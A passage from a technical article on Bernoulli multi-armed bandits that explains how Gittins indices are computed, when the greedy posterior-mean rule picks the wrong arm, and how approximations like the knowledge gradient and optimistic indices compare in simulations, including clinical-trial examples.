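After a first failure, W(1, 2) = 0. At the start, pulling is therefore worth

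0.5 − p + 0.75 × 0.5 × (13/6 − 3p) = 1.3125 − 2.125p

more than retiring. This is zero at p = 0.6176, the ratio found earlier for leaving if either of the first two pulls fails. No bisection is needed, because once the beliefs to abandon are fixed, the value is a straight line in p.

The upper bound can be deepened in the same way. Keep the recursion but suppose that θ is revealed after N pulls, so that the last layer becomes E[max(θ − p, 0)]/(1−γ). For the untried arm, the two last layers give:

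| Steps N | Last layer without further learning | Last layer with θ revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.6667 |
| 2 | 0.6176 | 0.6392 |
| 3 | 0.6189 | 0.6279 |
| 4 | 0.6200 | 0.6252 |

At the fourth step, the best plan continues after a failure for the first time. Two successes followed by a failure lead to Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.60. If p is about 0.62 and N = 3, the calculation stops there and the arm looks worse than the known one. With N = 4, the calculation includes one more pull, and a success would raise the mean to 0.67. That makes the arm worth keeping, which agrees with the index of Beta(3, 2), 0.6607, being above p.

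Running the procedure with both last layers doubles the computation, but the resulting interval is certain to contain the index, so no separate error bound is needed.

### Whole tables, and how long they take

A decision-maker usually wants the index of every belief an arm might reach, and from a given prior an arm can reach 5,151 beliefs within 100 pulls. Edwards computed the index of each one separately, with N = 200 and an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes on one ordinary processor. A failure lowers the index and a success raises it, so to save time the program uses the index of Beta(α, β−1) as a starting upper bound for that of Beta(α, β), and the index of Beta(α−1, β) as a starting lower bound.

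Edwards also tested the block method from the standard textbook by Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber, which took six times as long. It goes through a grid of rising payments, computing all the beliefs at once for each one. A belief's index is the first payment at which retiring is better than pulling. This is efficient when rough values will do, but one more decimal place requires ten times as many payments, whereas bisection needs only three or four more rounds.

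Katehakis and Veinott found a formulation that needs no trial payment. Instead of retiring, the decision-maker may restart the arm at any time, returning it to its starting belief. At the index, retiring and starting on the arm are worth the same, so an option to restart is worth as much as an option to retire. The index is therefore the value of the best play with restarts, multiplied by 1−γ. For the untried arm at γ = 0.75, the rule of restarting after a first failure and otherwise staying for good has a value v that satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 2.667 + 0.5 × v). This gives v = 2.4, and multiplying by 1−γ gives 0.6, the same as the one-step lower bound. Katehakis and Derman applied the idea to Beta beliefs. They cut the beliefs off at a total count L and set the last layer once to the value of never learning more, μ/(1−γ), and once to the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). Repeated updating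 then closes in on the index from both sides. Restarting removes the search over p, but the starting belief's value now appears in every equation, so the updates have to continue until the values settle instead of finishing in one backward pass.

For Bernoulli arms, simulation is a poor substitute for either method. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* compares simulation with calibration on 36 beliefs at γ = 0.8. Calibration took about 1.4 seconds for all 36. Simulation took over seven minutes at its crudest setting and about 18 hours at its most careful, where its estimates were still 0.0014 too high on average. Simulation is better suited to arms whose beliefs do not fit in a small table.

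How accurate the indices need to be depends on γ. Edwards quotes a bound by Glazebrook which implies that if every chosen arm has an index within d of the highest, the loss in total discounted reward is at most d/(1−γ)². If each index is correct to within 0.00005, d can be as large as 0.0001. The loss is then at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible total is 10, and at most 1 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible total is 100. Edwards expects a much smaller loss in practice, because arms with nearly equal indices seldom meet and choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

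The *gittins* package on GitHub is open source, and its page shows how to compute one index or a whole table with a single R command.

### A table of indices, and how to read it

The indices below for γ = 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reproduced in the online glossary entry *Gittens [sic] Index*. Those for γ = 0.99 come from Villar and colleagues, who cut off the calculation at 750 pulls.

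| Belief | Posterior mean | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5000 | 0.6211 | 0.8699 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.6667 | 0.7465 | 0.9102 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.7500 | 0.8062 | 0.9285 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.3333 | 0.4256 | 0.7005 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5000 | 0.5760 | 0.7844 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.6000 | 0.6607 | 0.8268 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.2500 | 0.3182 | 0.5671 |
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.4000 | 0.4641 | 0.6726 |
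| Beta(3, 3) | 0.5000 | 0.5554 | 0.7308 |

Katehakis and Derman's restart calculation agrees with the γ = 0.75 column to within 0.0003. Their tables give totals, so each entry must first be multiplied by 1−γ, which turns their 2.484 for Beta(1, 1) into 0.621.

Beta(1, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(3, 3) all have a mean of 0.5, but the learning component falls from 0.121 to 0.076 to 0.055 at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.99 it is three to four times as large and falls proportionally more slowly. With enough evidence it almost disappears, and Katehakis and Derman's index for Beta(100, 100) at γ = 0.75 is 0.502.

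Tables eventually run out, and for large evidence counts Chakravorty and Mahajan give an approximation by Whittle:

ν ≈ μ + μ(1−μ) / ( n √( (2c + 1/n) μ(1−μ) ) + μ − ½ ), where c = ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.9 it gives 0.590 for Beta(5, 5), where Katehakis and Derman have 0.568. For Beta(20, 20) it gives 0.526 against 0.520, and for Beta(100, 100) 0.505 against 0.504. All three values are too high, but the error falls from 0.022 to 0.001.

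The numbers in these tables are Beta parameters, which include the prior, not observed wins and losses. With a flat prior, an arm that has won twice and lost once has the belief Beta(3, 2), and its index at γ = 0.75 is 0.6607. *Gittens Index* labels its rows and columns as wins and losses and gives that arm an index of 0.7465, which is the index for Beta(2, 1), an arm with one win and no losses. If a known arm had a mean reward of 0.70, the wrong entry would favour pulling the uncertain arm again, even though its correct index is below 0.70 and the known arm is the better choice.

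It is easy to make a similar mistake with the R package, because `bmab_gi` takes α and the evidence count n, while `bmab_gi_ab` takes α and β. The untried arm is therefore entered as 1 and 2 in `bmab_gi`, but as 1 and 1 in `bmab_gi_ab`. Priors with parameters that are not whole numbers need their own table, since an arm that starts at Beta(0.5, 0.5) never reaches a belief with whole-number parameters. The procedure is the same for any positive α and β.

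## When does the highest posterior mean pick the wrong arm?

The Gittins index is the posterior mean plus the learning component, so the arm with the highest mean may not have the highest index. In the earlier example with beliefs Beta(2, 1) and Beta(5, 2), the greedy rule takes the second arm. At γ = 0.99, the table in Villar and colleagues lists an index of 0.9102 for the first arm and 0.8719 for the second, so the greedy choice is wrong.

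Call the arm with the highest posterior mean the leader and any other arm a rival. Write ℓ for the learning component. The rival has the higher index exactly when

ℓ(rival) − ℓ(leader) > μ(leader) − μ(rival)

The greedy rule picks the wrong arm when at least one other arm has a learning component that exceeds the chosen arm's by more than its posterior mean falls short. The pairs below all use γ = 0.99, with learning components calculated from the same table.

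| Leader | Rival | Rival's shortfall in mean | Rival's lead in learning component | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | 0.048 | 0.086 | rival |
| Beta(3, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.100 | 0.143 | rival |
| Beta(4, 4) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.167 | 0.172 | rival |
| Beta(3, 3) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.167 | 0.136 | leader |
| Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.124 | leader |

If the leader is a known arm, its learning component is zero, so by the condition the greedy choice is wrong when the known arm's reward p lies between the uncertain arm's mean and index. For an untried arm, that range is 0.50 to 0.62 at γ = 0.75, so the known arm with reward 0.58 was the wrong choice there. At γ = 0.99, the range is 0.50 to 0.87.

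### The leader has to be the better-tested arm

Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, defined the learning component and proved that, of two Bernoulli arms with the same posterior mean, the more uncertain one has the larger learning component. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, extended the result to a broad family of reward distributions. For Beta beliefs, two facts about the index matter here:

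- With the evidence count n fixed, the index rises with α. Beta(4, 2) has a higher index than Beta(3, 3).
- With the mean fixed, the index falls as n grows. At γ = 0.99 it goes from 0.870 for Beta(1, 1) to 0.650 for Beta(6, 6).

At a given posterior mean μ, a single result moves the mean of a Beta(α, β) belief less as n = α + β grows. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, give the step sizes: a success raises the mean by (1−μ)/(n+1), and a failure lowers it by μ/(n+1). For Beta(1, 1) both steps are 1/6, and for Beta(10, 10), which has the same mean, they are 1/42.

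Large changes in an arm's posterior mean are valuable because the decision-maker can switch arms. Suppose the alternative is a known arm paying 0.55. One success raises the mean of Beta(1, 1) to 0.667, high enough to stay, and after a failure the decision-maker switches to the known arm. One success raises the mean of Beta(10, 10) only to 0.524, and it would take three in a row to pass 0.55. Yu makes this precise by showing that the best achievable value is a convex (upward-curving) function of an arm's mean. Spreading the possible means further apart around the same average therefore raises the average value, and the arm with less evidence has the wider spread.

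The two facts together imply that the greedy choice can be wrong only when the leader, the arm with the higher mean, has more evidence than its rival. Suppose instead that the leader has no more evidence than the rival. By the second fact, increasing its evidence count to match the rival's while keeping its mean the same cannot raise its index. The two arms then have equal evidence and the leader has the larger α, so by the first fact its index is still higher than the rival's. The leader's true index is at least as high as that, so the greedy choice is right.

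So choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean can be wrong only if that arm also has the larger evidence count. Edwards and colleagues call an arm dominated when another arm has both a higher mean and less evidence, and they note that the index policy never pulls a dominated arm. But an arm with a higher mean and more evidence can still be the right choice. In the table above, Beta(3, 3) is the right choice over Beta(1, 2), even though it has twice the evidence.

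The argument is useful even when one arm's index is unavailable. In *Lecture 5*, notes from a Stanford course taught by Ashish Goel, Goodman (2009) compares an arm at Beta(1, 2) with one at Beta(10, 10) for γ = 0.99. He gives them made-up indices of 0.60 and 0.55 and chooses the first. That choice is correct, because the index of Beta(1, 2) is 0.7005, while that of Beta(10, 10) must be below 0.650, the index of Beta(6, 6), which has the same mean as Beta(10, 10) but less evidence.

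When two arms have equal posterior means, the greedy rule allows either one, but pulling the less-tested arm is optimal and doesn't lower the expected immediate reward. This result relies on geometric discounting over an infinite horizon. For a fixed number of undiscounted pulls, the statistician Donald Berry conjectured in 1972 that the less-tested of two equally promising Bernoulli arms is also the better first pull, and Yu listed that case as still open in 2011.

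The learning component depends on the mean as well as on uncertainty. Beta(1, 2) and Beta(2, 1) have the same evidence and the same variance, yet at γ = 0.99 their learning components are 0.367 and 0.244. A success raises the mean of the first by 1/6 and of the second by only 1/12. An arm with a higher mean also has less room for improvement, since no index can exceed 1. Learning components therefore tend to be larger for the arm with the lower mean. When the evidence is equal, as here, the first fact guarantees that the difference is never large enough to change the choice.

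### What a success and a failure change

After a success, the greedy rule and the index policy both stay with the arm just pulled, because the success raises that arm's mean and index and leaves those of the other arms unchanged. Berry, in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, proved that the optimal policy has this stay-on-a-winner property even for a fixed number of pulls, where the Gittins index does not apply.

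Once the two rules are pulling the same arm, they can diverge only after a failure. When the alternative is a known arm, the Bayes-optimal index policy never switches to it before the greedy rule does, because an arm's index is never below its mean. Suppose an untried arm with a flat prior is compared with a known arm whose success probability is 0.5, and every pull of the untried arm fails. The greedy rule switches after the first failure, when the mean drops to 1/3. At γ = 0.99 the index falls from 0.870 to 0.701, 0.567 and then 0.470, so the index policy switches after the third failure. At γ = 0.75 the index after one failure is 0.426, so both rules switch then.

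When both arms are uncertain, the index policy can also leave an arm sooner than the greedy rule. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the arms are at Beta(4, 3) and Beta(1, 2), with indices of 0.770 and 0.701. Both rules pull the first arm. If the pull fails, that arm moves to Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.695. The greedy rule stays with it because the second arm's mean is only 1/3, and would switch only after at least five more failures. The index policy switches immediately. If the second arm then fails, its index falls to 0.567 and the policy returns to the first. If it succeeds, its index rises to 0.784 and the policy stays with it.

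### The map for a known arm paying 0.5

To test their planner BAMCP, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, compared a known arm with mean reward 0.5 against an unknown arm with a Beta(α, β) belief, at γ = 0.95. They used Gittins indices to find the optimal choice for each pair (α, β) in a range that includes Beta(17, 19). The optimal choice depends almost entirely on β − α, the number of failures minus the number of successes, with the prior included in both counts.

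| β − α | Arm with the higher mean | Bayes-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | uncertain | uncertain |
| 0 | tie | uncertain |
| 1 | known | uncertain |
| 2 | known | known for α up to 5, uncertain from α = 6 |
| 3 or more | known | known |

Guez and colleagues count tied beliefs as cases where the posterior mean gives a different decision, but the greedy rule strictly prefers the wrong arm only when β ≥ α + 1.

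The greedy choice is wrong in a thin strip along the diagonal. At the upper end of the strip the margins are small. Beta(17, 19) has a mean of 0.472 and an index of 0.5044, so the uncertain arm is only slightly better than the known one. The range of posterior means where the greedy choice is wrong narrows as evidence accumulates. It is wrong at a mean of 0.333 for Beta(1, 2), but for an arm with 36 units of evidence it is wrong only if the mean is within about 0.03 of the known payment.

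In counts of failures, however, the strip gets slightly wider, from one extra failure to two. Let d = β − α. When n is large, the mean is ½ − d/(2n), so a pull yields d/(2n) less on average than the known arm. Each result changes d by one, up or down with nearly equal chances, and n hardly changes over the pulls that matter after discounting. Gains and losses relative to the known arm are therefore all proportional to 1/(2n), so n drops out of the decision. Only d and γ remain, which is why the strip stops widening for heavily tested arms.

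Now consider the plan of pulling until the arm has one more net failure than it has today, and then leaving for good. If the decision-maker never left, the expected loss would be d/(1−γ), in units of 1/(2n). Leaving avoids a loss of (d+1)/(1−γ) from that moment on. Let λ be the expected discount factor at that moment. The first pull either fails, which ends the wait, or succeeds, after which the count has to come back down by two steps. Therefore λ = γ(½ + ½λ²), which gives

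λ = (1 − √(1−γ²))/γ

The plan is worth following when λ(d+1) > d, or equivalently when d < λ/(1−λ). If it isn't worth following, neither is a plan that waits for more net failures before leaving.

At γ = 0.95, λ is 0.724 and the limit is 2.6, so a heavily tested arm is still worth pulling with two extra failures but not with three. This agrees with the upper part of the map. The same formula gives the limits for other discount factors. The column for α = 1 below comes from the tabulated indices and from Guez and colleagues' map.

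| γ | Most extra failures at which pulling is optimal, α = 1 | Heavily tested arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 6 |

At γ = 0.75, a greedy decision-maker who breaks ties towards the uncertain arm makes the optimal choice in both columns, but can still choose wrongly if the known arm has a different expected reward, such as 0.58.

### An arm that has failed its only trial

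If an untried arm fails on its first pull, its belief becomes Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. According to the map, the arm is worth pulling again at γ = 0.95.

Looking one pull ahead does not reveal this. A success would lead to Beta(2, 2), whose mean of 0.5 is only equal to the known arm's, and a failure would lower the uncertain arm's mean. Neither result gives a reason to prefer the uncertain arm for later pulls, and the pull itself gives up 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167 in expected reward. The one-pull lower bound from the previous section therefore stays below 0.5 for every γ.

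The gain appears when we plan two pulls ahead. One such plan stays with the uncertain arm if its first two pulls succeed, and switches permanently to the known arm as soon as one of them fails.

1. The first pull costs 0.167 on average. It succeeds with probability 1/3.
2. After a success the mean is 0.5, so the second pull costs nothing on average. It succeeds with probability 1/2.
3. After two successes the belief is Beta(3, 2) with a mean of 0.6. Every pull from the third onwards then gains 0.1 on average, and those pulls have a combined weight of γ²/(1−γ), which is 18.05 at γ = 0.95.

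Two successes happen with probability 1/6, so the expected gain is 1/6 × 0.1 × 18.05 = 0.301. Subtracting the expected loss on the first pull leaves 0.134.

The two-success plan breaks even when γ²/(1−γ) = 10, so γ = √35 − 5, or about 0.916. The best plan does a little better, since it also allows leaving after later failures. By the recursion from the previous section, it breaks even at about γ = 0.90, where the index of Beta(1, 2) is 0.500. So for discount factors between 0.90 and 0.916, trying the arm again is right even though the two-success plan doesn't break even.

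The trial is worthwhile even though five times in six the player returns to the known arm, after an expected loss of 0.167. Over repeated choices, the remaining sixth of cases make up for these losses, because the uncertain arm then yields 0.1 more than the known arm for as long as rewards still count.

### Discount factors near 0 and near 1

When γ is small, the learning component is too small to change most choices. The upper bound from the previous section, which supposes that one pull reveals θ exactly, makes this easy to quantify. It implies that the learning component is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average of max(θ − μ, 0). For a given mean, that average is largest when θ can only be 0 or 1, and it then equals μ(1−μ), which is never more than ¼. So the greedy choice is certainly right if the leader's mean is ahead by more than

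γ / (4(1−γ))

The bound is 0.028 at γ = 0.1 and 0.0625 at γ = 0.2, however little we know about the rival arms. At γ = 0.75 it is 0.75, which rules out almost nothing, although the actual learning components are much smaller.

As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy moves far from the greedy rule. Kelly (1981) proved in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* that it tends to what he calls the rule of least failures, which is to pull the arm with the fewest failures and break ties by choosing the one with the most successes. The result assumes that all arms start from the same prior and that this prior satisfies a mild regularity condition.

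This rule ranks an untried arm above one with a thousand successes and one failure. Roughly, this is because with a nearly endless future, almost any short-term loss is worth accepting to find an arm whose success probability θ is very close to 1. With a flat prior, the density of θ after s successes and f failures is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Near θ = 1, each success leaves the density almost unchanged, but each failure multiplies it by a number close to zero. An untried arm has a one in 1,000 chance of having θ above 0.999. For an arm with five successes and one failure, the chance is about one in 48,000, although its posterior mean is 0.75.

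A discount factor of 0.99 is still some way from this limit. In Villar and colleagues' table for that factor, an arm with five successes and one failure has an index of 0.886 and an untried arm has 0.870, so the optimal policy chooses the arm that has failed once. An arm with three successes and two failures (0.770) also ranks above one that has failed its only trial (0.701). Kelly's rule reverses both rankings, as does the optimal policy once γ is close enough to 1.

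#### One safe arm and many poor prospects

Goodman's notes include an example in which a high discount factor and many arms make the greedy rule look especially bad. One arm has the belief Beta(10^16, 10^16), so its success probability is effectively 0.5. Every other arm has the belief Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3, and γ = 0.999. The greedy rule pulls the first arm forever, because that arm's mean barely moves whatever the outcomes.

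Under Beta(1, 2) the chance that θ exceeds x is (1−x)². Each of the other arms therefore has one chance in four of being better than the safe arm and one in a hundred of having θ above 0.9. With 20 such arms, the chance that at least one is better than the safe arm is 99.7 per cent. With 300, the chance that at least one has θ above 0.9 is 95 per cent.

The number of arms affects how much a greedy decision-maker loses, but not whether the greedy choice is wrong. A single rival at Beta(1, 2) would be enough to make it wrong, because the rival's index is 0.70 at γ = 0.99 and the safe arm's is 0.5. The rival's index cannot be lower at γ = 0.999, because a decision-maker with a longer future can always copy the plan of one with a shorter future by quitting at random.

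### Problems in which the greedy rule is optimal

The condition also identifies problems in which the greedy choice is optimal, including one case within the Bernoulli bandit. If all arms have the same evidence count, the Gittins index and the posterior mean both rise with α, so they rank the arms in the same order. An experimenter who has tried every treatment ten times from the same prior can therefore choose the next one by its posterior mean. This is guaranteed only for that pull, because the evidence counts are no longer equal afterward.

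In some other bandit problems, the posterior mean and the Gittins index always rank the arms in the same order. *A class of bandit problems yielding myopic optimal strategies* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) considers independent arms that each draw rewards from one of the same two distributions. The decision-maker knows both distributions but not which arm has which. Banks and Sundaram prove that an arm's Gittins index strictly increases with the probability that the arm is of the better type. The posterior mean also rises with that probability, so the greedy rule (often called myopic) is uniquely optimal for every discount factor.

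The all-or-nothing arm from the proof by prevailing charges is an example. Let θ be 1 with probability q and otherwise 0. Pulling once and staying only after a success gives an index of

ν = q / (1 − γ + γq)

which rises with q. At γ = 0.9, an arm with q = 0.3 has an index of 0.811 and one with q = 0.5 has 0.909. The learning components are 0.511 and 0.409, so the worse arm is ahead by 0.10, but it is behind by 0.20 in the mean.

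When each arm can be only one of two types, a single number describes the belief about it, so two arms with the same posterior mean also have the same learning component. A Beta belief has two parameters, so arms with the same mean can have very different amounts of evidence behind them, and the ranking by mean can differ from the ranking by Gittins index. Adding a known arm to the two-type problem also removes the guarantee that the highest mean is the best choice, because the decision-maker has nothing to learn from that arm. The exception is a known arm whose expected reward matches that of one of the two types.

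*Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Feldman, 1962) studies two arms that are not independent. Their two reward distributions are known, but which arm has which is not. Feldman proved that, for any fixed number of pulls, always taking the arm more likely to be the better one is optimal. The Gittins theorem does not cover this problem, since every pull of one arm is also evidence about the other.

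The easiest case has success probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. A success on the first arm multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 7/3, and so does a failure on the second arm. The two arms are therefore equally informative, and only the immediate reward differs between them. According to Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, Bradt and colleagues proved this case, conjectured that the greedy rule was optimal for any two probabilities, and checked the conjecture for small numbers of pulls. Feldman then proved the conjecture, which was less obvious because arms with probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.5 are not equally informative. Rodman (1978), in *On the Many-armed Bandit Problem*, extended the result to more than two arms.

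Chen and colleagues study a decision-maker who maximises the expected utility of final wealth, which covers aims such as maximising the chance of reaching a target. They find the exact condition under which the greedy rule is optimal for every number of pulls, every prior probability and every starting wealth. The condition is that, with one pull left, the better arm gives at least as much expected utility as the other at every level of wealth. For arms that pay 0 or 1, any utility function that never falls as wealth grows satisfies this. It follows that in Feldman's problem with two Bernoulli arms, the greedy rule maximises the probability of at least k successes in n pulls for all k and n, as Nouiehed and Ross had conjectured.

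These results depend on the structure of the uncertainty. *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kelley, 1974) allows the two possible pairs of success probabilities to be any pairs and works out when the greedy rule is optimal, which for many pairs it is not. Suppose the first arm has a known success probability of 0.5, the second is equally likely to have 0.9 or 0, and ten undiscounted pulls remain. The second arm's mean is 0.45, so the greedy rule stays with the first arm and expects 5 successes. Trying the second arm once, and keeping it only after a success, gives an expected 6.57. The greedy rule does worse because only the second arm provides evidence about which arm is better, and the rule never pulls it. In Feldman's problem, pulling either arm provides such evidence.

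## How much does the greedy rule lose, and how much do simple corrections recover?

When the greedy rule leaves an arm after a few bad results, that arm's posterior mean stays the same until the rule pulls the arm again. If the remaining arms perform well enough, the rule never goes back. This is usually called lock-in, and economists also call it incomplete learning.

Suppose γ = 0.95, a known arm gives 0.4 per pull, and an untried arm has belief Beta(1, 1) and true success probability θ = 0.9. The greedy rule tries the untried arm first because its posterior mean, 0.5, is higher than 0.4. With probability 0.1 that pull fails, the belief becomes Beta(1, 2) with mean 1/3, and the greedy rule switches permanently to the known arm. (Later runs of failures add about 0.001 to the chance of this.) After a first-pull failure, the rule loses an expected 0.5 on every later pull. Those pulls have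 a total discounted weight of 19, so the loss is 9.5, compared with the expected total of 18 from always pulling the better arm.

The index policy keeps the arm even after two opening failures. The belief is then Beta(1, 3), with mean 0.25, and the two-success plan from the previous section shows why leaving would be premature:

1. The next pull gives up 0.15 on average and succeeds with probability 1/4.
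2. After a success the mean is 0.4, so the following pull costs nothing on average. It succeeds with probability 2/5.
3. After two successes the belief is Beta(3, 3), and every later pull gains 0.1. Those pulls have a combined weight of 18.05.

The expected gain is ¼ × ⅖ × 0.1 × 18.05 = 0.18, more than the 0.15 given up. After a third failure the mean is 0.2, so one more pull would give up 0.2. The expected gain from that pull would be less than 0.18 even if a success revealed θ exactly, so the index policy abandons the arm. With θ = 0.9, the probability of three opening failures is 0.001, a hundredth of the greedy rule's risk.

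A value of 0.9 favours the policy that waits longer. Averaged over the flat prior, half of all games begin with a failure. Trying the arm again at that point is worth at least 0.59 more than leaving, so the greedy rule loses at least 0.95 × ½ × 0.59 = 0.28 per game. The Bayes-optimal total is at most 11.52, so the average loss is at least 2.4 per cent, and it comes from rare, large mistakes.

### The optimal rule can lock in too

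The index policy also abandons the good arm once in a thousand games, and doing so is optimal given the rewards observed. The economist Michael Rothschild made this point in 1974 about a shop that experiments with prices because it does not know the demand for its goods. Even with optimal experiments, the shop may settle permanently on the wrong price, and two identical shops may end up charging different prices. Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai proved in 2000 that such incomplete learning is a general feature of optimal play in discounted bandits.

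As the first section showed, such lock-in keeps the regret per pull from falling to zero. To fix this, Gutin and Farias (*Optimistic Gittins Indices*) raise γ towards 1 as the game goes on, so the decision-maker becomes more patient and eventually returns to arms it had given up on.

The two rules differ in degree, in how often each settles permanently on a worse arm and how many extra pulls it uses to avoid that.

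### Tests with fixed success probabilities

Guez and colleagues tested the greedy rule on eight arms, seven with a success probability of 0.6 and one with 0.9, at γ = 0.99. They ran 300 pulls, which carry 95 per cent of the total discounted weight, and used 1,000 runs of the Gittins index policy as the benchmark. They report their results only in a plot, but a short calculation shows roughly how the greedy rule performs here.

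With flat priors and ties going to the current arm, the greedy rule stays with an arm until its failures outnumber its successes, because only then does its mean drop below the 0.5 of the untried arms. The lead of successes over failures is a random walk. For an arm with success probability θ above ½, the chance that the lead ever falls to −1 is (1−θ)/θ, which is 2/3 for an arm at 0.6 and 1/9 for the arm at 0.9. The greedy rule therefore has a one-in-three chance of never leaving a 0.6 arm once it tries it. It ends up with the best arm in only about 32 per cent of runs, and its expected total is about 208 successes, compared with 270 for always pulling the best arm and 191 for picking an arm at random on every pull.

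The index policy is optimal on average over the prior, but it isn't guaranteed to win tests like this one, because the arms (seven at 0.6 and one at 0.9) were not drawn from a flat prior. In the example with the known arm at 0.4, the index policy is ahead by about 0.94 when the untried arm's θ is 0.9. When θ is 0.1, the greedy rule is ahead by at least 0.47, because it usually leaves the untried arm after one pull, while the index policy usually pulls it three times.

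With that caveat, the clinical-trial simulations by Villar and colleagues are the most informative because they give full numbers. Their "current belief" rule is the greedy rule. Patients arrive one at a time, each treatment is an arm with a flat prior, and the simulation repeats each trial 10,000 times. The table gives the average number of patients treated successfully. Thompson sampling, which the next part explains, assigns treatments at random but favours those more likely to be best.

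| Trial (true success rates) | Equal randomisation | Thompson sampling | Greedy | Gittins index | Everyone on the best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 patients (0.3, 0.5) | 59.2 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| 423 patients (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5) | 148.0 | 172.2 | 184.9 | 198.3 | 211.5 |
| 80 patients (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 36.0 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 48.0 |

In the two larger trials, the greedy rule achieves 58 per cent of the possible improvement on equal randomisation, and the index achieves 74 and 79 per cent. In the smallest trial, the gap is smaller, with 41 per cent for the greedy rule and 47 per cent for the index, because there is little time to use what is learned.

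The averages don't show how differently the two rules fail. In the two-arm trial, the greedy rule stopped giving patients the better treatment in 17.3 per cent of runs, and the index did so in 0.35 per cent. Yet the index is only 2.5 successes ahead on average, because its reliability requires giving some patients the worse treatment in nearly every trial. It does this to 19 patients on average, losing 0.2 successes each time. The greedy rule gives the worse treatment to 32 patients on average, but the runs that lock in on that treatment account for roughly 25 of those 32, and the other runs average fewer than ten. The standard deviation of the total is 12.0 successes for the greedy rule and 7.1 for the index. With four arms the gap is wider: the greedy rule makes the wrong choice in 26.9 per cent of runs and the index in 0.5 per cent, with standard deviations of 36.8 and 13.7.

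Lock-in also biases the observed success rates. A treatment that does worse than its true rate early on gets no more patients, so its observed rate stays low. In the two-arm trial, the control treatment's true success rate was 0.30, but its average observed rate at the end was 0.14 under the greedy rule and 0.23 under the index.

The greedy rule and the index have a serious drawback if the trial must also establish which treatment works. The chance of detecting the better treatment was 81 per cent with equal randomisation, 36 per cent with the index and 23 per cent with the greedy rule. Villar and colleagues suggest giving the control treatment to one patient in every K, where K is the number of arms, and using the index for the rest. In the larger four-arm trial, this detected the better treatment 92.5 per cent of the time and still averaged 182 successes, almost as many as the greedy rule.

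### Cheap corrections

Most practical rules add a term to the posterior mean, or randomise around it, without computing the index. One way to compare them is to return to the example of a known arm with mean reward 0.4 at γ = 0.95 and count how many initial failures on the untried arm it takes before each rule switches to the known one.

| Rule | Leaves after this many opening failures | Chance of that if θ = 0.9 |
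|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2 | 0.01 |
| Gittins index | 3 | 0.001 |
| Optimistic Gittins index, one step | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Posterior quantile at level γ | 5 | 0.00001 |
| Thompson sampling | never for good | – |

#### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient rule chooses as if the next pull were the last to provide information. It scores each arm by its posterior mean plus γ/(1−γ) times the expected increase in the highest posterior mean from pulling that arm once. After one failure in the example, a success would raise the initially untried arm's mean to 0.5, above the known arm's, so the rule pulls it again. After two failures, a success would raise the mean only to 0.4, which is not enough to change the choice, so the rule switches to the known arm one failure too early. On average over the prior, this error loses between 0.01 and 0.07 per game, compared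 with at least 0.28 for the greedy rule, so one step of lookahead recovers most of the loss in this example.

The knowledge gradient rule can also go badly wrong. Suppose two arms start with flat priors, and one has failed once and the other twice, so the beliefs are Beta(1, 2) and Beta(1, 3). The optimal choice is the Beta(1, 2) arm, which has the higher mean and less evidence. But a failure would only lower its mean to 0.25, equal to the other arm's mean, so the rule assigns no value to learning about it. A success on the Beta(1, 3) arm would raise that arm's mean from 0.25 to 0.4, above 1/3, and this possibility adds 0.32 to its score at γ = 0.95. The scores are 0.33 for Beta(1, 2) and 0.57 for Beta(1, 3), so the rule pulls the Beta(1, 3) arm. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook identified this weakness in their 2016 paper and proposed comparing each arm with a known arm instead of its actual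 rivals, which gives the one-pull lower bound on the index.

#### Optimistic Gittins indices

Gutin and Farias's optimistic index errs in the other direction. It is the upper bound derived earlier, with θ revealed after K pulls, so it is too high and the rule explores too much. With K = 1, it can be computed in a few steps of Newton's method. In the example, the rule makes a fourth attempt that the optimal policy would not make. That attempt loses 0.2 in a quarter of all games, or about 0.04 per game after discounting.

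Their main experiment draws the success probabilities of ten Bernoulli arms from the uniform prior, so it is a fair test of Bayesian rules. It has 1,000 repetitions of 1,000 pulls each. The index rules use a discount factor of 1 − 1/(100+t) at pull t.

| Rule | Mean regret | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gittins index | 17.5 | hours |
| Optimistic index, K = 3 | 18.0 | 0.89 s |
| Optimistic index, K = 1 | 18.1 | 0.19 s |
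| Information-directed sampling | 19.0 | 8.11 s |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.7 | 0.05 s |
| Thompson sampling | 27.4 | 0.01 s |

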